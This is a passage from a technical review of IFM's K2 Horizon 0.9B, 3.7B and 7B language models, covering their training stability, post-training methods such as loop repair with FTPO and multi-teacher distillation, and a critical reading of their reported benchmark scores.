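The 0.9B's documentation is harder to reconcile. *K2-Horizon* says the model was trained at 128K with a RoPE base of 1 million, and its mid-training recipe does not mention YaRN. Yet IFM's September model card and vLLM's guide, *K2 Horizon 0.9B*, both give 8,192 tokens as the original context length and use YaRN to extend it. Perhaps IFM also used YaRN in mid-training and left it out of the recipe. Researchers who want to continue training the 0.9B would need to know whether it did, because the YaRN setting changes the position encoding at every length.

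IFM tested long-context ability during mid-training with RULER, a benchmark whose tasks include finding facts planted in long texts. After stage 3, the 7B scored 95.5 at 4K tokens, 91.1 at 32K, 82.7 at 64K and 76.9 at 128K. The 375B-A23B scored 90.7 at 128K, so the 7B loses accuracy much faster as the text grows. The RULER results stop at 128K, a quarter of the 7B's window, and do not include the 3.7B or the 0.9B.

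### Loss curves

Loss is the prediction error that training is meant to reduce. IFM divided each model's loss throughout pre-training by that model's median loss over the last 1% of steps. The resulting curves for the 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models nearly coincide. This division guarantees that the curves meet at the end, but not that they agree earlier.

Bergsma and colleagues, whose approach IFM followed, had found that curves match in this way when developers scale the training settings with the size of the run. If the pattern is reliable, a small run can show what curve to expect from a healthy large one, and a departure from that curve is an early sign of trouble. K2 Horizon extends the evidence to runs of 22 trillion tokens. It does not show that scaling the settings caused the match, because IFM reports no full-size run with badly scaled settings. The comparison also leaves out the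 0.9B model, which had a different schedule and vocabulary.

### Loss spikes and rollbacks

Sometimes the loss jumps suddenly and then usually recovers. To count these spikes in the same way for every model, IFM measured how far the loss $y_t$ at each step was above its recent median $m_t$, relative to its usual fluctuation:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}_t}$$

$\text{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of recent losses from their running median. The factor 1.4826 makes $z_t$ comparable to a number of standard deviations. A spike begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends once it has stayed below 2 for three steps.

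If a run did not recover, IFM restarted it from a saved checkpoint. IFM counted restarts that discarded more than 250 steps as rollbacks.

| | 0.9B | 3.7B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes in the final run | 65 | 225 | 403 |
| Spikes in discarded training | 2 | 1 | 106 |
| Share of spikes in first 40% of run | 91% | 46% | 43% |
| Rollbacks | 3 | 1 | 43 |
| Steps lost in deepest rollback | 6,005 | 453 | 22,124 |

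The 7B's deepest rollback discarded about 440 billion tokens of training, or 2% of the run. IFM's analysis focuses on the 375B-A23B and does not explain why the 7B was so much less stable than the 3.7B. The learning rate is an unlikely cause, since the 3.7B's was higher. Data order may have contributed. The 3.7B and the 36B-A4B were trained on the data in a different order from the 7B and the 32B, and they needed fewer rollbacks (one and five, respectively). But data order cannot be the whole explanation, because the 7B had nearly five times as many spikes as the 32B on the same batches.

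The 0.9B's spikes came mostly early, while the other two models had them throughout. IFM suspects that the constant learning rate was the cause. This fits the pattern, but the 0.9B also differs from the other two in size and token count. The 7B's rollbacks used extra computing time but caused no obvious lasting damage. Its loss curve follows those of the other two, and its scores after mid-training are in line with its size.

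### Scores before post-training

IFM used its own software to test the models at the end of mid-training, and ran the same tests on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. The table compares the K2 Horizon models with Qwen's base models, which have had no post-training.

| Benchmark | K2 7B | Qwen3.5 9B Base | K2 3.7B | Qwen3.5 4B Base | K2 0.9B | Qwen3.5 0.8B Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.3 | 87.4 | 80.7 | 84.3 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
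| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 75.7 | 80.7 | 73.0 | 77.2 | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 87.8 | 81.0 | 84.4 | 78.0 | 43.8 | 23.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.9 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 68.8 | 27.8 | 27.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1 | 93.9 | 92.3 | 92.5 | 53.1 | 50.7 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 87.6 | 85.1 | 88.2 | 76.5 | 12.3 | 1.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 91.0 | 89.2 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 53.2 | 15.8 |
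| IFEval (following instructions) | 89.9 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 78.5 | 43.1 | 38.9 |

The K2 models had already trained on chat and agent data, while the Qwen base models, according to IFM, had not. IFM accepts that this gives its models an advantage, which probably explains much of their lead on IFEval. All three K2 models score lower than the Qwen models on MMLU and higher on AIME 2026 and BBH, as one might expect given how much worked reasoning is in their training data. The 3.7B model's slight lead over the 7B on AIME 2026 means little because the test has only 30 problems.

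The 0.9B's results need more careful interpretation, partly because its backbone is almost 50% larger than that of Qwen's 0.8B, with 0.88 billion parameters against 0.60 billion. IFM also highlights the 0.9B's large lead over the post-trained Qwen3.5 0.8B on GPQA Diamond, 27.8 to 11.6. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25, and the 0.9B did little better than that. The Qwen model's score of 11.6 suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

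Scores can also swing sharply during training. About 20,000 steps into stage 1, the 3.7B model's scores fell by roughly 28 points on MMLU-Pro and 15 on GSM8K, with no spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint IFM tested. IFM does not explain the drop. Researchers using the intermediate checkpoints should test several neighbouring ones before drawing conclusions from any single score.

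## Post-training and the repair of repetitive loops

Post-training improved the 0.9B's mathematics far more than the 7B's. On AIME 2026, the 0.9B scored 12.3 at the end of mid-training and 48.5 in its final form, while the 7B rose only from 87.6 to 90.2. Different test settings could explain part of the 0.9B's rise, but they are unlikely to explain a fourfold increase. The 3.7B and the 7B had learned most of their competition mathematics before post-training began, and IFM used this phase mainly to improve their performance on long agentic tasks.

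*K2-Horizon* describes one recipe for the 3.7B and the 7B and another for the 0.9B.

| | 3.7B and 7B | 0.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Separate experts, with coding started from a maths-trained checkpoint | Maths, code, maths, code, then separate experts for instruction following and STEM |
| Combining the experts | Weight merging | Task arithmetic |
| Next stage | Supervised fine-tuning on 250 billion tokens | Multi-teacher on-policy distillation |
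| Loop repair | Final Token Preference Optimization | None reported |
| Logged training time | 13.2 days (3.7B), 14.1 days (7B) | 3.6 days |

The times leave out the loop repair and the 0.9B's first maths stage, for which IFM has no logged duration.

In its account of small-model post-training, IFM gives no numerical results from ablations, which are tests that change one step of a recipe and keep the rest the same. It reports only in words that coding training went better from a maths-trained checkpoint, that alternating maths and code got the 0.9B model past a failed run, and that the loop repair worked. It describes the merging, fine-tuning and distillation but does not compare them with alternatives at these sizes.

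### Reinforcement learning of separate experts

IFM trains several copies of a model, called experts, each in one domain, instead of mixing all the domains in a single run. Mixing lets a skill from one domain help in another straight away, but some domains can improve at the expense of others. Xu (2026) calls this a see-saw: reinforcement learning on mathematics, for example, can shorten a model's reasoning and harm its open-ended writing. Each expert also takes less computing to train than a mixed run, and different teams can train experts at the same time. IFM chose separate experts for these practical reasons and plans to return to mixed training later.

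For the 375B-A23B, IFM trained experts in search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. In describing the 3.7B and the 7B, it names only mathematics and coding. The 32B and the 36B-A4B had no reinforcement learning, so in this respect the 7B's recipe is closer to the largest model's than to the 32B's.

The algorithm is a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model makes $G$ attempts at each problem $q$, and a program or a judge model gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$. The advantage of an attempt measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

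$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the group provides no training signal, and IFM discards it.

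Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{t \in T_i}\rho_{i,t}\,A_i\,\log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})\right]$$

where $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $i$ and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives it. This makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. The set $T_i$ contains only tokens that the model wrote itself, so the model does not learn to imitate search results or program output. Dividing by $|T_i|$ gives a long attempt no more weight than a short one.

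Separate machines produce the attempts, often with slightly older parameters than the trainer is using, and the factor $\rho_{i,t}$ corrects for this difference. It is the token's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability under the older ones, and IFM capped it at 2. IFM lists such settings, including 8 to 128 attempts per problem, for the five experts of the 375B-A23B but not for the small models.

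IFM also measured what reinforcement learning had added to the large model's office-work expert. The share of tasks solved in a single attempt rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, while the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from strengthening existing abilities. A small model has fewer abilities to strengthen, so the same measurement for the 7B or the 0.9B would have been useful.

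### Coding after mathematics

IFM found that the coding expert did better when it started from a maths-trained checkpoint than from the end of mid-training. The maths training may have helped because both subjects require careful step-by-step reasoning. But starting from the maths checkpoint also gave the coding expert more reinforcement learning in total, which could also explain the improvement. IFM does not report a coding run of the same total length that would separate the two explanations.

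### Merging the experts

Merging combines the parameters of several experts into one model in a few minutes, without further training. IFM applied supervised fine-tuning to a merged model for each of the 3.7B, the 7B and the 375B-A23B, but it describes the merging method only for the 375B-A23B.

That method has two parts. The first, ISO-merger, treats each matrix of parameters as a set of directions with a strength for each. It keeps the original strengths and combines the experts' changes to the directions, allowing for changes that several experts share. IFM used ISO-merger for matrices that process every token, which in a dense model such as the 7B would be all of them. The second part, RAM, works on one parameter at a time and averages only the experts that changed it, so a change made by a single expert keeps its full size.

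In the 375B-A23B, merging kept most of what the experts had gained. On τ³-Banking, a test of customer service with tools, the model scored 11.0 before reinforcement learning, its expert scored 24.0 and the merged model scored 19.5. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the merged model scored 65.2, higher than its expert's 60.7. IFM does not report these figures for the 3.7B or the 7B, so readers cannot tell how much a small model loses in the merge.

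### Supervised fine-tuning

After merging, IFM fine-tuned the 3.7B and 7B models on 250 billion tokens of demonstrations each, in 2,500 steps of about 100 million tokens. The learning rate stayed constant for the first 200 billion tokens, then fell to a tenth of its peak on a cosine schedule over the last 50 billion. The last stage of mid-training used 200 billion tokens and otherwise nearly the same settings, so supervised fine-tuning was in effect another stage of mid-training on different data.

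Two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, wrote most of the tasks and demonstrations. For the first 200 billion tokens, IFM used all the demonstrations, including those that ended in failure, much as it had left pre-training solutions unchecked. For the last 50 billion, it replayed only the correct ones. IFM does not report a training run that used only correct demonstrations.

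These data drew heavily on agentic tasks. IFM collected about 73,000 software-repair tasks and 59,000 terminal tasks from public sources, not counting duplicates between them, and had models attempt them to produce demonstrations. The 3.7B and 7B models were therefore trained on the kinds of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which probably explains part of their high scores on those benchmarks.

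IFM had also trained the models on agentic work during mid-training, before post-training began. It used three formats for describing tools and three for calling them, in all nine combinations, to teach the models what a tool does instead of one fixed syntax. For normal use, IFM chose to describe tools in Markdown, a simple text format, because it took 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON.

Bad demonstrations can teach a model bad habits, so IFM ran its agentic data through many automatic checks. One demonstration passed them all even though the agent sent the same useless command in 819 of its 1,241 turns. The agent wrote new reasoning each time, so every turn looked normal by itself. IFM caught the loop only by checking the terminal's output, which never changed.

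Fine-tuning on good demonstrations can remove this kind of repetition. At the end of mid-training, the 375B-A23B got stuck in 12.9% of its Terminal-Bench trials, sending interrupt or exit commands for at least five turns in a row. Reinforcement learning lowered this only to 11.6%, but fine-tuning brought it below 1%. The fine-tuning data included many examples of an agent waiting for a slow program. The small models had a different kind of loop, which occurs within a single response.

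### Why small models get stuck

In a repetitive loop, or "doom loop", a model repeats the same passage until it reaches its length limit, without ever giving an answer. One such response can make an agent fail a whole task. IFM attributes the problem in the 3.7B and 7B models to extensive training on long tasks, and considers small models especially vulnerable to this effect.

Liquid AI, which makes small language models, explained these loops in more detail in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* in July 2026. According to the company, a model that does not know how to continue tends to fall back on common openings such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". These can start a useful check, but they can also restart reasoning that the model has just finished. Each repetition then makes the next one more likely, until its probability is close to 1. A low temperature makes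 the loops worse because the software then almost always picks the most likely token.

IFM's reinforcement learning may also have failed to address the loops. When an attempt reaches the token limit, IFM counts its reward in the group's average but does not train on the attempt, to avoid penalizing long reasoning. A response that loops until the limit is treated the same way, so training never directly makes the loop less likely. IFM states this rule for its reinforcement-learning system in general, and it probably applied to the small models too.

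Software can also discourage repetition while the model is running by lowering the probability of tokens the model has already used. Liquid AI regards this as a stopgap that can make answers worse. Mathematical reasoning, for instance, has to repeat the same symbols many times.

### Final Token Preference Optimization

Paech, Roush and colleagues developed Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) in *Antislop* (2025) to reduce the stock phrases that language models overuse. In stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, the name Elara appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human writing. Liquid AI, with Paech as lead writer, then adapted the method to repetitive loops.

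FTPO is one of several methods that train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected text. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO; Rafailov et al., 2023), usually compares whole responses, while FTPO compares single tokens at one point in an unfinished response.

To build its training set, Liquid AI had the model answer hard mathematics and coding questions at a low temperature. It counted a response as looping if a passage repeated at least four times and covered at least 60 characters. The rejected token is the one that begins the first repeat. The chosen tokens are up to 20 other plausible continuations from the model's own candidates at that point. IFM likewise took its pairs from the looping outputs of the 3.7B and the 7B, but it does not give its thresholds or number of pairs.

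In an invented example, a user asks how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 6 or 8. The model calculates that 16 are divisible by 6, 12 by 8 and 4 by both, which gives 24. It then writes, "Wait, let me count the multiples of 24 again. There are four, so the answer is 24." It could finish here, but its most likely next token is another "Wait", which would start the same check again. FTPO makes "Wait" the rejected token at this position and "Therefore", "Thus" and "Hence" the chosen ones. If these were the only four candidates, training might change their scores as follows.

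| Next token | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (rejected) | 5.0 | 58% | 3.5 | 16% |
| Therefore | 4.0 | 21% | 4.5 | 43% |
| Thus | 3.5 | 13% | 4.0 | 26% |
| Hence | 3.0 | 8% | 3.5 | 16% |

If the probability of repeating were the same after every pass, the training would reduce the chance of four repeats in a row from about one in nine to about one in 1,600. In a real loop, each pass makes escape less likely, so the training targets the first repeat. The model can still write "Wait" elsewhere, when there is something to check.

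The first part of the loss pushes each chosen token's score $y_c$ above the rejected token's score $y_r$ by a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c \ln\left(1 + e^{\,m - \Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_{c} w_c}, \qquad \Delta_c = y_c - y_r$$

The weight $w_c$ is $(m - \Delta_c)/m$, kept between 0 and 1, so a chosen token stops contributing once its lead reaches the margin. With a margin of 2, "Therefore" in the example has a lead of 1 after training and a weight of one half. Two further terms keep the rest of the model's behaviour in place:

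$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FTPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$ penalises changes to the chosen and rejected tokens' scores only beyond a small range. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$ penalises any change to the other tokens' scores. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

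These restraints matter because lowering the probability of a model's most probable tokens can easily damage the model. Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on the same pairs with FTPO and with DPO. FTPO removed 83–92% of the unwanted phrases and kept writing quality within 1% of the original, while DPO removed 80–82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points. Liquid AI found that even FTPO training had to stop early, usually when the chosen tokens had overtaken the rejected one in 35% of cases, because longer training harmed the model and often created new loops.

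### Loop rates before and after

IFM writes that FTPO "almost entirely removes runaway generations" from the 3.7B and 7B models while leaving standard benchmark scores unchanged. IFM does not give a loop rate for either model before or after FTPO. The closest published figures come from Liquid AI's tests of other models.

| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B, early checkpoint (Liquid AI) | 10.2% | 1.4% |
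| Qwen3.5-4B (Alibaba), always choosing the likeliest token | 22.9% | 1% |
| K2 Horizon 3.7B and 7B | Not reported | Not reported |

These results make IFM's claim believable, especially since Qwen3.5-4B is close in size to the 3.7B K2 Horizon model. They do not show how often the K2 Horizon models loop, because the rate depends on the model, the questions and the temperature. Liquid AI found that one round of training can expose new places where loops begin, and it sometimes ran several rounds.

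IFM reports the largest gains on agentic tasks such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it reported a score of 39.1 for the 7B in September and 44.6 for the repaired model in November. But FTPO may not account for the whole difference. In its tests of compressed models, IFM also lists 39.1 for the uncompressed 7B, with context limited to 65,536 tokens, whereas the November test allowed 256K. If the two figures of 39.1 come from the same run, part of the gain could be due to the longer limit. Some of the 7B's other scores also rose between September and November, including SWE-bench Verified from 70.6 to 72.4, although IFM attributes only the Terminal-Bench and HLE scores to the repaired checkpoint. Testing both checkpoints under the same settings would show how much of the gain comes from FTPO.

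IFM calls the repaired checkpoints "later" ones, so the versions it released in September probably lacked the repair. A sample command on the September card loads one specific version of the 7B, and anyone who still uses that command may get a model that loops more often.

### Entropy collapse in the 0.9B

The 0.9B ran into trouble earlier, during reinforcement learning. When IFM applied its maths recipe to a late mid-training checkpoint, the model's entropy collapsed and its performance fell. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

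$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \ln p_v$$

Ten equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2.3, while a 99% to 1% split between two tokens gives only 0.06. Entropy normally falls somewhat as a model grows more confident, but if it collapses, the model writes almost the same thing every time, whether or not it is right.

GRPO depends on differences between attempts at the same problem. If the attempts are nearly identical, they usually earn the same reward, and IFM discards the group. The model then stops finding better solutions for training to reinforce.

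To solve this, IFM trained the 0.9B on mathematics, then code, then mathematics again and finally code again. After the first coding stage, the model's mathematics started improving again. Coding problems reward different kinds of text, which may have restored some variety, but IFM does not explain why the sequence worked, and its account of the small models includes no entropy measurements.

A simpler remedy is to add a small reward for entropy itself. IFM did this for two of the 375B-A23B's experts but does not mention trying it on the 0.9B. The four-stage sequence worked once, but there is no evidence that it is the best way to prevent a collapse. The log for the first maths stage is missing, which will make it harder for other researchers to study what happened.

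### Task arithmetic

From the last coding checkpoint, IFM trained two experts in parallel, one for following instructions and one for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). It combined them by task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022. The idea is to treat what an expert has learned as the difference between its parameters and those of the checkpoint it started from. Adding the differences together should add the skills:

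$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\left[(\theta_{\text{IF}} - \theta_0) + (\theta_{\text{STEM}} - \theta_0)\right]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the last coding checkpoint, $\theta_{\text{IF}}$ and $\theta_{\text{STEM}}$ are the two experts, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the changes to keep. IFM does not give the value of $\lambda$. If a parameter was 0.50 in the coding checkpoint, 0.53 in the instruction expert and 0.49 in the STEM expert, its merged value with $\lambda = 1$ is 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.52.

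Merging works well when the experts change different parameters, or change the same ones in compatible ways. When they change the same parameter in opposite directions, as in this example, the changes partly cancel. Starting both experts from the same checkpoint helps because it keeps their parameters fairly close together. IFM does not report the merged 0.9B model's scores, so the size of any loss is unknown.

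### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

The final stage for the 0.9B was multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which replaced supervised fine-tuning. IFM lists teachers for three areas: mathematics and code, STEM, and instruction following. These areas match those of the experts from the earlier stages, so the teachers were most likely versions of the 0.9B.

In this method, the teachers are often the same size as the student. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), they are usually copies of the student's own base model, specialised with reinforcement learning. Using the 0.9B's own experts as teachers also avoided a vocabulary mismatch with the larger K2 Horizon models. The method compares probabilities token by token, which is straightforward only if teacher and student share a vocabulary.

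The name comes from the report on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash model, which the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* credits with introducing the method. In *MOPD*, Ma and colleagues (2026) later studied the method in its own right as a way to combine the skills of several specialised models. Their abstract reports better results than training on the specialists' finished texts or running reinforcement learning on all domains together.

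For each question $x$, the student writes an answer $y$. The teacher for that subject, $\pi_{d(x)}$, then gives its own probabilities for every next token in the student's answer. IFM does not print its loss, but the usual form is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{d(x)}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

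where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The inner sum is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when they agree. Reinforcement learning gives a 10,000-token answer a single reward, whereas this method gives feedback on each of the 10,000 tokens.

The student learns from its own samples because in use it will have to continue its own text. Fixed demonstrations mostly cover the situations that a good model reaches. When a small model makes an early mistake, it reaches a situation that the demonstrations did not cover and has not learned how to recover. *On Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that this happens quickly in long tasks. When the student writes the answer, the teacher's probabilities show what a better model would do next, even after a wrong step.

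Reverse KL penalises the student heavily for giving high probability to a token that the teacher gives low probability. If the student gives a token 50% and the teacher 1%, that token adds about 1.96 to the divergence. If the probabilities are swapped, the token's own contribution is close to zero. This suits a small student, which can learn one good way of continuing without reproducing all of the teacher's alternatives. It can also narrow the range of the student's answers, which is a drawback for a model whose entropy had already collapsed.

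According to *On Policy Distillation*, a common way of estimating the method's loss from single tokens is brittle in long tasks. IFM does not say which estimator it used, or how the 0.9B model scored immediately before and after this stage.

Distillation might also have reduced repetitive loops in the 0.9B, since the student's own loops would appear in its samples. But once a passage has repeated several times, a teacher of the same size may also assign a high probability to further repetition. IFM reports neither a loop rate nor an FTPO stage for the 0.9B. It recommends running the model at a temperature of 0.6, compared with 1.0 for the 7B. In Liquid AI's tests, lower temperatures made loops more frequent.

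## Reported scores

IFM published two sets of scores for its small models, one on the model cards in September 2026 and the other in *K2-Horizon* in November. It tested its own models both times. In the November tables, the 7B comes first on seven of the 11 benchmarks that include a rival's score, the 3.7B on eight of 11 and the 0.9B on five of eight. Each model comes second on the rest. These rankings depend on the test settings and on IFM's choice of rivals.

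### Tests and settings

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | IFM's settings for the 3.7B and 7B |
|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking | Help a bank's customers, using the bank's tools | Artificial Analysis setup |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | Context reset at 95,000 tokens (7B only) |
| BFCL v4 | Write correct requests to tools | At most 8,192 tokens per turn |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 500 bugs in real software | 256K context, no internet access |
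| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks at a computer's command line | 256K context, 250 turns, two hours, three attempts |
| SciCode | Write programs for scientific research | Three attempts |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solve 1,055 programming-contest problems | 500K output tokens, four attempts |
| HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) | Answer 2,158 expert-level questions in many subjects | 256K output tokens, one attempt |
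| GPQA Diamond | Answer multiple-choice science questions | 256K output tokens, five attempts |
| AA-LCR | Answer questions about long documents | 32K output tokens, one attempt |
| AIME 2026 | Solve 30 competition mathematics problems | 500K output tokens, 32 attempts |
| HMMT February 2026 | Solve 33 problems from another mathematics competition | 256K output tokens, 16 attempts |

When a model makes several attempts, its score is their average, so extra attempts make the score steadier without raising it. Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests language models, combines some of these benchmarks into an index, and IFM followed the company's setup for those benchmarks.

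IFM used high reasoning effort throughout. In the AIME and LiveCodeBench tests, it set an output limit of about 500,000 tokens, roughly 15 times the minimum of 32,768 that it recommends to users. A device generating 20 tokens a second would need nearly seven hours to reach that limit. Most answers are probably far shorter, but IFM does not give average lengths alongside its settings, so readers cannot tell how many correct answers the lower limit would have cut off. For someone running the 7B on a laptop, the mathematics scores are best read as what the model can do with almost unlimited time.

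BFCL used very different settings, with a temperature of 0.01 and a much tighter limit on each turn, so its scores are closer to what a user with limited time would get.

### The 7B

The September GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 scores below come from IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-Uno* (2026), the page for an add-on that speeds up the model. The other September scores come from the 7B's model card.

| Benchmark | K2 7B, September | K2 7B, November | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B | Granite 4.2 8B |
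|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking | 25.8 | 25.8 | 7.0 | – | 7.6 |
| BrowseComp | 59.0 | 59.0 | – | – | – |
| BFCL v4 | – | 67.0 | 65.7 | 60.5 | 48.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.6 | 72.4 | 50.8 | 30.6 | 47.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 39.1 | 44.6 | 29.2 | 27.3 | 18.4 |
| SciCode | 31.6 | 33.6 | 27.5 | 38.2 | 30.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | – | 72.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| HLE | 18.6 | 19.5 | 14.9 | 15.7 | 9.7 |
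| GPQA Diamond | 77.1 | 75.6 | 80.6 | 75.3 | 63.1 |
| AA-LCR | 68.0 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 61.7 | 43.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 86.3 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 79.6 | 90.6 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 73.3 | 77.8 | 65.7 | 63.1 | 66.5 |

The 7B's largest lead is on SWE-bench Verified, where it fixed 108 more bugs than Qwen3.5 9B. Its lead on AA-LCR, 68.0 to 65.3, is much less certain. IFM asked each of that benchmark's 100 questions once, so the difference is about three questions.

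The September card was more flattering to the 7B, which ranked first in all eight rows. Each row compared it with three rivals, but not always the same three. In the SciCode row, IFM included Mistral Small 4, which scored 28.0, and left out Gemma 4 12B. Gemma's score, reported in November, was 38.2, well above the 7B's. The card also had no rows for GPQA Diamond or AIME 2026. On the September figures, the 7B would have come second on GPQA Diamond and third on AIME 2026, behind Granite and Qwen.

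IFM's changes to the comparison models did not always help its own results. For τ³-Banking, it added Muse Glimmer 30B, which has more than three times as many parameters as the 7B and came close to it with a score of 24.0.

On BrowseComp, the 7B scored 59.0, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 54.9 and DeepSeek V4 Flash at 53.5. But IFM ran the 7B with a DeepSeek method called Discard-all. When the context reaches 95,000 tokens, the software deletes the accumulated searches and web pages, so the model can keep searching long after it would otherwise have run out of room. According to the card, the other models may have used different harnesses, so the result does not show that the 7B is better than GPT-5 at web research. IFM left these other models out of the 7B's table in November.

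### Changes between September and November

Seven of the 7B model's scores changed. *K2-Horizon* attributes two of the changes, on Terminal-Bench and HLE, to later checkpoints that IFM had trained to avoid repetitive loops, but does not explain the other five. Six of the seven new scores were public before the November report. LLM Reference's *K2 Horizon 7B* (2026), a page that collects published scores, listed them on 12 October, less than six weeks after the launch.

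Some of the changes, including the 1.5-point drop on GPQA Diamond, are small enough to be chance. The gain on SWE-bench Verified meant fixing nine more bugs out of 500, and in September IFM gave two scores for that test, 70.6 on the model card and 70.1 on the add-on's page. The gain on HLE was about 19 more correct answers out of 2,158 questions.

The rise on AIME 2026, from 86.3 to 90.2, is harder to attribute to chance. With 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, it amounts to about 37 more correct answers out of 960. If the AIME score came from the original checkpoint, as IFM's note implies, the test conditions must have changed. IFM may have raised the output limit or changed how it graded answers, but it reports neither.

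The Terminal-Bench score rose the most, by 5.5 points. With three attempts at each of the benchmark's 89 tasks, that is about 15 more successes out of 267 attempts. The loop repair probably helped, though a longer context limit may account for some of the gain.

### The 3.7B

IFM compared the 3.7B model with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and a model it lists as G9v3 3B. The scores are from November.

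| Benchmark | K2 3.7B | Qwen3.5 4B | Granite 4.2 3B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | G9v3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking | 17.7 | 6.8 | 5.6 | – | – |
| BFCL v4 | 64.6 | 55.7 | 50.8 | 36.8 | 47.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 41.2 | 32.2 | 1.8 | 16.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 39.7 | 25.8 | 13.9 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| SciCode | 25.8 | 16.1 | 24.9 | 16.4 | 17.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 64.5 | 55.8 | 69.7 | 59.9 | 49.1 |
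| HLE | 14.0 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.9 | 77.1 | 55.9 | 51.3 | 43.8 |
| AA-LCR | 58.0 | 61.0 | 24.3 | 17.3 | 40.7 |
| AIME 2026 | 90.8 | 85.7 | 80.2 | 54.2 | 59.6 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 75.2 | 61.6 | 57.2 | 34.7 | 34.1 |

The 3.7B leads by 24.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, an even larger margin than the 7B's. It is also well ahead on Terminal-Bench and both mathematics tests. Its main weakness is GPQA Diamond, where Qwen3.5 4B leads by 8.2 points. Granite 4.2 3B is better at programming contests but fixed only about half as many bugs on SWE-bench Verified.

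The 3.7B model is somewhat larger than these competing models when its token tables are counted, but the difference in size alone is unlikely to explain its leads.

The 3.7B model may have lost some scientific knowledge in post-training. Its GPQA Diamond score fell from 73.3 at the end of mid-training to 68.9 after post-training, while the 7B's rose from 73.9 to 75.6. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, LLM Reference's *K2 Horizon 3.7B* (2026) lists 83.6 for the finished model, compared with 85.7 before post-training. These figures are only weak evidence of a decline, since the test settings may differ between stages. Still, a decline outside agentic work would not be surprising, because much of the fine-tuning data came from agentic tasks.

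### The 0.9B

IFM tested the 0.9B on fewer benchmarks and at a temperature of 0.6. It added two programming benchmarks that it did not run on the 3.7B or the 7B, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which test the ability to write short Python functions. The September card and the November report list the same scores, except that the card has no HLE row.

| Benchmark | K2 0.9B | MiniCPM5 1B | Qwen3.5 0.8B | Qwen3.5 2B |
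|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 28.0 | 25.2 | 25.3 | 43.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 65.2 | 16.5 | 75.6 |
| MBPP+ | 68.0 | 60.6 | 35.4 | 67.7 |
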